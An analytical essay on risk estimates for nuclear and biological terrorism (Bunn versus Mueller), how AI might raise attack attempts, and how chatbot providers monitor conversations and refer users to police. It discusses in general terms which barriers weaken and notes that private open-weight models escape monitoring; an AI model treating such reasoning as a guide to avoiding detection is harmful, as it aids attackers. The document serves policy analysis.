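Long before chatbots, researchers argued about attempts and barriers when debating whether terrorists could set off a nuclear bomb. Matthew Bunn of Harvard gave an illustrative estimate of a 29% chance of an attack somewhere in the world within a decade. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, put the odds at about one in three billion. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that published estimates differed by a factor of up to a billion.

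*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) estimates risk from the number of attempts, meaning significant efforts to acquire a nuclear weapon or the material for one. Some earlier models instead gave each nuclear site a fixed chance of theft, so the risk grew with the number of sites. In Bunn's model, each group makes at most one attempt a year. He assumed two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in any year, which works out to six attempts a decade on average.

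| How the group tries to get a weapon or material | Chance of choosing this route | Chance that it works | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| A government supplies it | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% |

Bunn then estimated that a group that got this far had a 40% chance of getting a working bomb and, if it did, a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying 20% by 40% and 70% gives a success rate of 5.6% per attempt. (The printed equation has 0.5 instead of 0.05 for the government route, but 5.6% is correct.) With 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years. If a successful attack would cost $4 trillion, the expected loss is $1.17 trillion a decade.

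Bunn called this one plausible set of numbers and invited readers to substitute their own. He knew of three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, which implied that each group had a 10–20% chance of trying in a given year. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using 10–20% instead would lower the ten-year risk to 11–21%.

According to a University of Ottawa paper by Kwok, Mueller drew on Michael Levi's work to describe a plot as twenty steps, with failure at any one of them ending it. Mueller argues that no single step is impossible, but that completing all of them nearly is. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) calls the likelihood of success "vanishingly small". If twenty barriers each let through a third of the people who reached them, the odds of passing them all would be one in 3.5 billion, close to Mueller's figure. Downes and Hobbs describe his figure as an annual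 probability, but a chain of barriers gives the odds for a single attempt.

A chapter on nuclear alarmism from the Cato Institute similarly argues that terrorists would have to bribe insiders who might betray them, recruit scientists who were both highly skilled and completely loyal, and keep the project secret for months or years. They would then have to smuggle the bomb to its target and hope that it worked.

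If Mueller's odds are right, success would remain very unlikely even after many attempts. Six attempts would have about one chance in 500 million of producing a success, and 1,000 attempts about one in three million. The Cato chapter also gives a reason to expect few attempts. It suggests that terrorist groups may have looked briefly into nuclear weapons and found that an enormous effort would probably fail.

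The choice between the two estimates has large consequences for policy. Bunn calculated that even a 1% risk per decade would mean an expected loss of $4 billion a year, enough to justify a lot of spending on security. If each attempt had a one in three billion chance of success, six attempts a decade would mean an expected loss of about $800 a year.

### What divides Bunn and Mueller

Bunn and Mueller disagree more about the odds that an attempt succeeds than about the number of attempts. If Bunn's estimate of the number of attempts were a hundred times too high, his model would still give a risk of about 0.3% a decade, more than a million times the risk from six attempts at Mueller's odds.

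Bunn and Mueller disagree far more about how hard each step is. Bunn's 5.6% is what twenty barriers would give if 87% of groups got past each one, whereas Mueller's figure implies that about a third would. Part of this gap may come from how they divide up the work. Bunn has three broad stages, and splitting a stage into smaller steps doesn't make it any harder. If we divided his 40% chance of ending up with a working bomb into seven equal steps, each step would need about an 88% chance of success. Someone who saw each step as a serious hurdle and gave it a one-in-three chance would get one in 2,187 for the same work.

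Bunn and Mueller also consider different attackers. Bunn counts only groups sophisticated enough to have some chance of success, and assumes that they will choose the route they think most likely to work. He notes that some research reactors with dangerous material had little more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Mueller doubts that any terrorist group is remotely capable of getting a bomb, and if he is right, Bunn's count of capable groups should be zero.

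The most important mathematical question is whether the barriers are independent. People who can get past one technical barrier can often get past the next, because both require the same knowledge, money or organisation. Bunn and Wier argue that if a highly capable group obtained enough nuclear material, we would have little reason to be confident that it couldn't use it. Obtaining the material would itself show that a group was unusually capable.

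Barriers can stop far fewer attempts when attackers differ in skill. As an invented example, suppose there are ten barriers, and half of all attackers could get past any given one. If getting past one barrier doesn't make an attacker more likely to get past the others, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. Now suppose that a tenth of attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at each barrier, while the rest have about a 46% chance. The average chance at each barrier is still 50%, but 3.5% of attempts succeed, 36 times as many as in the first case, and skilled attackers account for nearly all the successes.

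The barriers look weaker further along the chain because the unskilled people have already dropped out. In this example, the first barrier stops half of those who reach it, but the last stops only 11%. Multiplying pass rates is still correct if each rate covers only the people who got past all the earlier barriers. It is a mistake to multiply an average attacker's chances of passing each barrier.

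Barriers can also be linked in a way that supports Mueller's argument. Bringing in more experts makes a bomb easier to build but the plot harder to hide, so a group that solves its technical problem may have worse odds of avoiding the police. The Cato chapter's account of bribed insiders and hired criminals is mostly about this kind of conflict. If such conflicts are common, multiplying the odds of overcoming each barrier as if they were independent overstates the chance of success.

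### Why the historical record doesn't settle it

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since Bunn published his model. Under his model, the chance of no such attack in that time was 50%, so its absence is only weak evidence against him. It is stronger evidence against Allison, who wrote in 2004, according to the Cato chapter, that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not.

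There are too few failed attempts to estimate the success rate well. If we count six attempts and all of them failed, the success rate could still be as high as 39%, since six failures in a row would then have about a 5% chance. The count is also disputed. The Cato chapter traces the story of al-Qaeda's uranium purchase in Sudan to a defector who had been caught stealing $110,000 from the group, and cites two other people who said the purchase never happened.

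Someone unsure whom to believe should weight each estimate of the risk by how likely it is to be right, rather than pick a figure in the middle. If we think there is a 10% chance that Bunn's numbers are right and a 90% chance that Mueller's are, the risk over a decade is 2.9%, almost all of it from the possibility that Bunn is right. With ten times as many attempts, the risk would be 9.7%.

Downes and Hobbs think any such number is misleading. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", one with too little data to support a meaningful probability. They point out that Bunn based his black-market estimates on two groups, neither of which succeeded in buying nuclear material. They also object that models like his treat all terrorist groups as alike and give them fixed odds, although terrorists adapt to new defences. They think a model should use a group's aims and beliefs to work out the chance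 that it tries, rather than rely on an expert's estimate. But they value Bunn's model as a way to organise a discussion and find out where people disagree.

This is a fair objection to the 29% and one-in-three-billion figures. It applies less to the question of how much the risk would change with extra attempts, which we can partly answer without knowing how likely anyone is to succeed.

### Newcomers with worse odds

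For that question, what matters is how able newcomers are compared with existing attackers. Suppose there are m newcomers for every existing attempt, and a newcomer's chance of success is r times an existing attacker's. Then:

successes with newcomers ÷ successes without them = 1 + m × r

The ten existing attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, give 0.2 expected successes. If 90 newcomers each make one attempt with a 0.1% chance, they add 0.09, for a total of 0.29. There are then ten times as many attempts but only 1.45 times as many expected successes. The table shows how the result changes if the newcomers are more or less able.

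| Newcomers' chance of success | Expected successes from newcomers | Total | Compared with no newcomers | Newcomers' share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.209 | 1.05 times | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.45 times | 31% |
| 0.22% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 times | 50% |
| 0.5% | 0.45 | 0.65 | 3.25 times | 69% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.5 times | 82% |
| 2% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 10 times | 90% |

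Newcomers account for most of the successes once r is greater than 1/m. With nine newcomers for each existing attempt, for example, each newcomer must be more than a ninth as likely to succeed as an existing attacker. On Righetti's estimates, a science graduate without AI has between a fiftieth and a fortieth of a biology PhD's chance of making a virus and overcoming the practical obstacles, so at least 40 graduates would have to try for every PhD before graduates produced most of the successes.

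Bunn similarly says in a note that adding al-Qaeda's smaller offshoots to his list of groups would not have raised the overall risk drastically, because their chance of success was so low.

However, a group's average chance of success can be low even if a few of its members are capable. Ninety newcomers with a 0.1% chance each add 0.09 expected successes, as do 89 with no chance and one with a 9% chance. A researcher who tested a handful of the second group would probably miss the one person who could succeed. That person might be a trained scientist who had overestimated the difficulty of an attack or had never thought of one. AI seems less likely to change the minds of such scientists than of beginners, because scientists can judge the difficulty for themselves, but very few of them would be enough to matter.

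Newcomers also change which defences are worth having. In his testimony, Levi complained that planners worried too much about the "Ten-Foot Tall Terrorist", who can evade almost any defence, and too little about less capable groups that are still dangerous. Suppose a cheap defence stops 90% of newcomers but no existing attackers. Before the newcomers arrive, it prevents no attacks. If 90 newcomers arrive, each with a 0.5% chance of success, it cuts their expected successes from 0.45 to 0.045 and the total, including existing attackers, from 0.65 to about 0.25.

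### How visible barriers work twice

A barrier that people know about reduces attacks in two ways, and the two effects multiply. Some people don't try, because p is lower or C is higher in their decision rule, and some of those who do try fail.

In an example about nuclear security, Bunn supposes that better security halves the chance of a successful theft and lowers the chance of a black-market purchase by 40%, and that groups respond by making 20% fewer attempts. The risk over a decade falls from 29% to 14%. If the groups hadn't noticed the better security and had tried as often as before, the risk would have been 17%. The 20% is his assumption, but he expects most groups' estimate of their chance of success to influence them substantially.

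(Another of Bunn's examples contains an error. A counterterrorism policy removes a fifth of the groups and lowers the others' success rate by 40%, and he reports that the risk falls to 9.4%. He applied the 40% cut to the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% success rate per attempt. The correct result is about 15%.)

The airport security measures of 1973 also seem to have both deterred hijackers and made their attempts less likely to succeed. On flights from US airports, attempts fell by 80% and the chance of success fell from 30% to 5%, which together would cut successful hijackings to about a thirtieth of their former rate. If would-be hijackers had kept trying as often as before, the rate would have fallen only to a sixth. Deterrence may explain less of the drop than this implies, because the figures leave out people whom security stopped at the gate.

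AI that only makes a barrier look weaker removes the first effect and leaves the second. The table uses invented numbers to compare that kind of AI with AI that actually gets people past the barrier.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate per attempt | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| A barrier everyone knows about | 20 | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| AI makes the barrier look weak | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
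| AI gets people past the barrier | 100 | 2% | 2 |

Making the barrier look weak multiplies successful attacks by five, but that is still only a quarter as many as there would be without the barrier. A secret barrier would have the same result. If the 80 people who return are less able than the 20 who were never deterred, and each have only a 0.1% chance of success, expected successes rise from 0.1 to 0.18.

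A chatbot can probably weaken some kinds of deterrence more easily than others. It can make a scientific problem look manageable by laying out a plan. But Bunn also recommends sting operations, in which government agents pose as buyers or sellers of nuclear material, partly to make real buyers and sellers afraid of each other. A chatbot can't tell a user whether a particular seller is a government agent, so it should reduce that fear less than it reduces the belief that the science is too hard.

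People deterred by a barrier may also switch to a different kind of attack. Downes and Hobbs cite Enders and Sandler's finding that after airports installed metal detectors, terrorists turned to other hostage-takings and to assassinations, which killed as many civilians. When AI undoes deterrence, some of the extra attempts may therefore come from people who would otherwise have carried out a different attack. The net harm is then smaller than the number of new attempts suggests, unless the attack they switch to is much deadlier.

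### When each side is right

Barriers make extra attempts nearly harmless if newcomers are almost certain to fail compared with existing attackers, or if everyone's chances are so low that a much higher risk would still be acceptable. If attackers face twenty independent barriers that each stop half the people who reach them, an increase from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 raises the chance of at least one success from about 0.1% to about 1%. People might accept a 1% chance of an attack that would injure a few people, but not of an epidemic that could kill millions.

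Extra attempts matter most where newcomers can do nearly as well as existing attackers. Some online scams are probably like this, because a beginner can buy ready-made tools and try thousands of times. Successful scams could then rise almost in proportion to attempts. Most beginners are much less likely to succeed with biological weapons, but the barriers protect us less than their number suggests if a few skilled people can get past all of them.

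AI can make an attack look much easier only if it looks difficult now. Shootings already look easy, so a chatbot can't make them look much easier. The attacks that look hardest mostly have the strongest barriers, so attempts could increase most where each one is least likely to succeed. The exception would be an attack that looks much harder than it is. Accurate information about it could by itself bring in newcomers with a real chance of success, even if AI never helped them carry it out.

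## How more attempts change the barriers themselves

The calculations so far mostly assume that newcomers don't affect anyone else's chance of success. That is reasonable for some barriers. A thousand beginners failing to grow cells at home don't make the task easier or harder for the next person. But police and the staff who check suspicious orders at synthetic DNA companies have limited time. Both attackers and defenders can also learn from earlier failures. More attempts could therefore raise or lower the success rate per attempt.

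### What failed attempts reveal

Inexperienced attackers often give themselves away. Studies of lone attackers have found that between 21% and 76% revealed something about their plans beforehand, depending on what the researchers counted. Counting angry remarks about an enemy would include many attackers, but also a great many people who never attack anyone. A stated plan to bomb a particular building is rarer but much more useful to the police.

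If newcomers are more careless than existing attackers, the police should catch a larger share of them. This makes things harder for the existing attackers only if the newcomers lead the police to them, for example by joining a group and then talking about it.

Failed attacks can make later attempts harder. Police who arrest a failed attacker can examine their purchases, messages and equipment, and learn what to look for next time. The airport security measures of 1973 made hijacking much harder, but it took several years of frequent hijackings to bring them about.

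Attackers learn from failures too, though how much depends on the crime. A hacker usually finds out within seconds that a login or a message didn't work, and can change it and try again, so he can learn from thousands of failures. Someone whose biological experiment fails may not know why. A lone attacker who fails in private is also unlikely to tell anyone else what went wrong, whereas police forces can share what they find. For biological weapons, defenders probably learn more than attackers do from each failure they discover, but they never find out about many failures.

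### When a hard weapon replaces an easy one

A chatbot that makes a difficult weapon look manageable might waste the time of people who would otherwise have carried out a simpler attack. Imagine 100 people who are considering shootings. Without the chatbot, 30 of them would go ahead and kill an average of five people each, or 150 in total. Now suppose the chatbot persuades all 100 to try to make a biological weapon instead, and they all fail. If they all then give up, there are no shootings. If half return to their original plans, there are 15 shootings, and if all of them return, the 30 shootings are only delayed.

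Even if nobody returns, the diversion could increase deaths. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of causing an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. The 100 people would then cause 1,000 deaths on average, compared with 150 from the shootings. The diversion saves lives on average only if each person's chance is below 0.015%.

Failure doesn't always end the danger. Aum Shinrikyo switched to sarin after its biological weapons failed. People who abandon a biological project may have run out of money or attracted the police, but they may also have become more committed to violence. There are no good figures on how often people switch to other weapons.

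The argument from wasted effort also doesn't apply to newcomers, who weren't planning a simpler attack they could be diverted from. If a newcomer fails with a biological weapon and then buys a gun and commits a shooting, the shooting is an extra attack that began with the chatbot.

### When investigators run out of time

Suppose investigators can follow up 100 attempts a year and stop 90% of those. Each attempt they don't stop has a 2% chance of success. If there are 80 attempts a year, investigators follow up all of them and eight continue, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.16 a year.

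If the number of attempts rises to 400, investigators still follow up only 100 and stop 90, so the other 310 continue. If the newcomers are as able as the original 80 attackers, the expected number of successes is 6.2. AI hasn't made anyone more skilled, but the success rate per attempt has risen from 0.2% to 1.55%, so five times as many attempts produce 39 times as many expected successes.

The result changes if the newcomers are less able, and if investigators can tell who the dangerous people are. The table gives the expected number of successes with 400 attempts.

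| How investigators choose cases | Newcomers as able as the original 80 | Newcomers a tenth as able | Newcomers with no chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| The original 80 first | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

In this example, newcomers with no chance of success increase the expected number of successful attacks almost eightfold if investigators choose cases at random, although the break-even rule treated them as harmless. Investigators follow up only 20 of the original 80 attackers and stop 18, leaving 62 to continue rather than eight. If the police instead received 320 false alarms that they couldn't tell from the 80 real cases, the expected number of successes would also be 1.2.

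Real investigators don't choose at random, and an angry teenager with no materials probably looks different from a trained chemist who is buying them. Governments can also hire more investigators, although training them takes time and the number of attempts could rise quickly. Even if investigators were so busy that they stopped nobody, the expected number of successes among the original 80 attackers would rise at most tenfold, to 1.6.

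Barriers that don't depend on anyone's time won't weaken in this way. A lack of laboratory skill, for example, stops the four-hundredth beginner as well as the first. DNA screening depends partly on people's time. Software can compare any number of orders with a list of dangerous sequences, but a person may have to decide whether a flagged customer is legitimate. AI industry leaders have asked the US Congress to make such screening compulsory, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Such a law would help most if suppliers also had enough staff to check the orders their software flagged.

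### Attempts that AI companies can see

People who plan an attack with a widely used chatbot leave a record that its provider can read. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag worrying conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned all three of a target, a method and a time.

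In 2026 OpenAI reported a Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida to the FBI after he used ChatGPT to plot the rape and murder of his former girlfriend, according to Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend* (2026). 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) describes messages in which he planned to wait for her in her gym's car park and shoot her if she wouldn't take him back. The FBI passed the conversations to the local sheriff's office, where detectives compared them with texts he had sent her and arrested him on 29 May. Leduc's *Un internaute condamné après avoir été dénoncé au FBI par ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats and a communications offence, and received eight years' probation.

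The man said his former girlfriend didn't know about the threats he had typed into ChatGPT. She could have reported his unwanted calls and texts, but perhaps only OpenAI could have warned the police about his plan. It is less clear how close he was to carrying it out. He told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

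In a Brazilian case that is still unresolved, a 36-year-old farmer spent about two months telling ChatGPT of plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack public places and kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities, and police detained him on 19 June. Uçar (2026), in *ChatGPT'ye öyle şeyler yazdı ki, FBI devreye girdi*, reports that police found bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope at his home, and that a police chief said he had researched the poison ricin. He denies the accusations. A court released him after about 54 days with an electronic tag and ordered him to stay away from his son.

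His lawyer argues that conversations with a chatbot don't prove a crime, and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, a court can't tell whether he or ChatGPT suggested the violence, or whether he was playing out a story.

OpenAI has also failed to report someone who went on to kill. It banned an account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, according to a letter from its vice president of global policy to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). Staff had considered telling the police but found no credible and imminent planning. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some saw them as warning signs. OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after the police had named the suspect.

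O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its current criteria. The company had begun revising those criteria some months before the letter, and it promised to strengthen them further in response to the shooting. So defenders do learn from their mistakes, but here they learned partly from a successful attack.

### Referrals and false alarms

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't say how many led to arrests, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The figure therefore can't show whether attempts are rising. It would also grow if OpenAI loosened its criteria, as it has done, or gained users.

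OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases. One was the Brazilian case, but the police detained the farmer in June, before the quarter began, so he can't be one of the 200. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no figure for violence referrals in the first half of the year, although it lists 126,597 child-safety reports. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said whether these reports will include false alarms.

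False alarms are hard to avoid when very few users are dangerous. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning violence. An automated system that flags 90% of the planners and one in 10,000 of everyone else would flag 450 planners and about 50,000 harmless people. If staff refer all 450 planners and 1% of the harmless people to the police, the police receive about 950 reports, and more than half are false alarms.

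Even with full access to the records, it would be hard to measure how many referrals are false alarms, because if the police step in early, nobody finds out what the person would have done. An arrest or a guilty plea doesn't settle this, since threatening someone is a crime even if the person making the threat doesn't mean to carry it out.

Requiring an imminent risk keeps the number of referrals down, but it suits some attacks better than others. A man who says he will shoot someone this month clearly meets the standard. Someone asking early questions about a biological weapon may be a year away from having one, or may never get one. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended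 the accounts but didn't report any of them to the authorities, and US law didn't require it to.

Many of these users were probably curious, joking or testing the chatbot. If OpenAI had reported all of them, it might have given investigators several hundred false alarms. But a suspended user can go elsewhere, and police who never hear about the conversation can't connect it with a later purchase or a relative's warning. CybersecAsia also reports that current and former employees of major AI companies have seen more questions about mass violence. This could be an early sign of more attempts, though asking a question takes far less effort than a sustained attempt.

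### The privacy objection

Many people objected when OpenAI's policy of reporting some users to the police attracted attention in 2025. Futurism noted that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the privacy people expect from a therapist, lawyer or doctor. A public defender asked what the policy would mean for lawyers who use AI to sort through evidence. Someone could also type threats in another person's name to send the police to that person's home.

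Reporting could also make people less safe. 虎嗅网 argues that users who fear monitoring may censor themselves, which would hide people who need help. Therapists have faced this problem since the Tarasoff case of the 1970s, in which a California court ruled that they must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten. Therapists can't protect victims if they never report patients, but patients may not talk openly if they fear being reported. American law allows technology companies to disclose messages in an emergency, but lets them choose what standards to apply.

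Some people who stop confiding in a chatbot may also drop their plans because they fear the police. Others may keep planning and ask only narrow technical questions, which are harder to recognise as dangerous. The chatbot would also lose any chance of talking them out of it. Nobody knows which response is more common, so it isn't clear whether publicising referrals to the police prevents more attacks than it makes harder to detect.

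### Models that nobody monitors

None of this monitoring covers someone who runs an open-weight model privately. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model. The conversations stay on the user's computer, so the developer can't flag them, ban the user or call the police. It also can't take back copies people have already downloaded. If someone uses an open-weight model through a website, the company running the website may be able to see what they write.

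Beginners are probably more likely to use a popular chatbot, because it is easier and they may not think about monitoring. AI companies may therefore see a larger share of beginners than of careful, experienced attackers. In the example with 400 attempts, suppose 300 of the attackers use monitored chatbots and companies report half of those. The police receive 150 genuine reports, which is more than they can follow up. If fear of being reported leads 100 of the 300 to switch to private models, the number of reports falls to 100. The police can follow up all of these, but the reports no longer include the people who took the most care to hide.

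Attackers who use private models can still be noticed when they buy materials, look for somewhere to work or alarm the people around them. But if AI companies' reports become a large part of how the police find attackers, a shift to private models would weaken policing as a barrier, even if the number of people attempting attacks stayed the same.

### Harm from attempts that fail

An attempt can fail to achieve its aim and still hurt people. A bomb might go off early in a block of flats, or an attack meant to kill hundreds might kill three. Even a device that never explodes can cause disruption, as when 80 properties were evacuated after Charles Thomson's device was found. Investigations cost money and can harm people who have done nothing wrong. If the Brazilian farmer never meant to hurt anyone, his 54 days in custody are an example of that harm.

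We can include these costs by adding the harm from failures to the harm from successes:

expected harm = attempts × [success rate × harm per success + (1 − success rate) × harm per failure]

Suppose ten people a year try to bomb something, each with a 2% chance of success. A successful bombing does $10 million of damage, and a failed one costs $100,000 in injuries, evacuations and police work. The expected harm is about $3 million a year, a third of it from failures. If 90 newcomers with no chance of success join them, the expected number of successful bombings doesn't change, but the expected harm rises to about $12 million.

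For attacks that could kill thousands, a small chance of success usually matters more than the cost of failure. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion of damage, or roughly $8 million a death. At that rate, a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic that kills 10,000 people has an expected cost of about $83,000, close to the cost of a failed bombing in the example. Unless newcomers' chances are below one in a million, the main danger from their biological attempts is that one might succeed.
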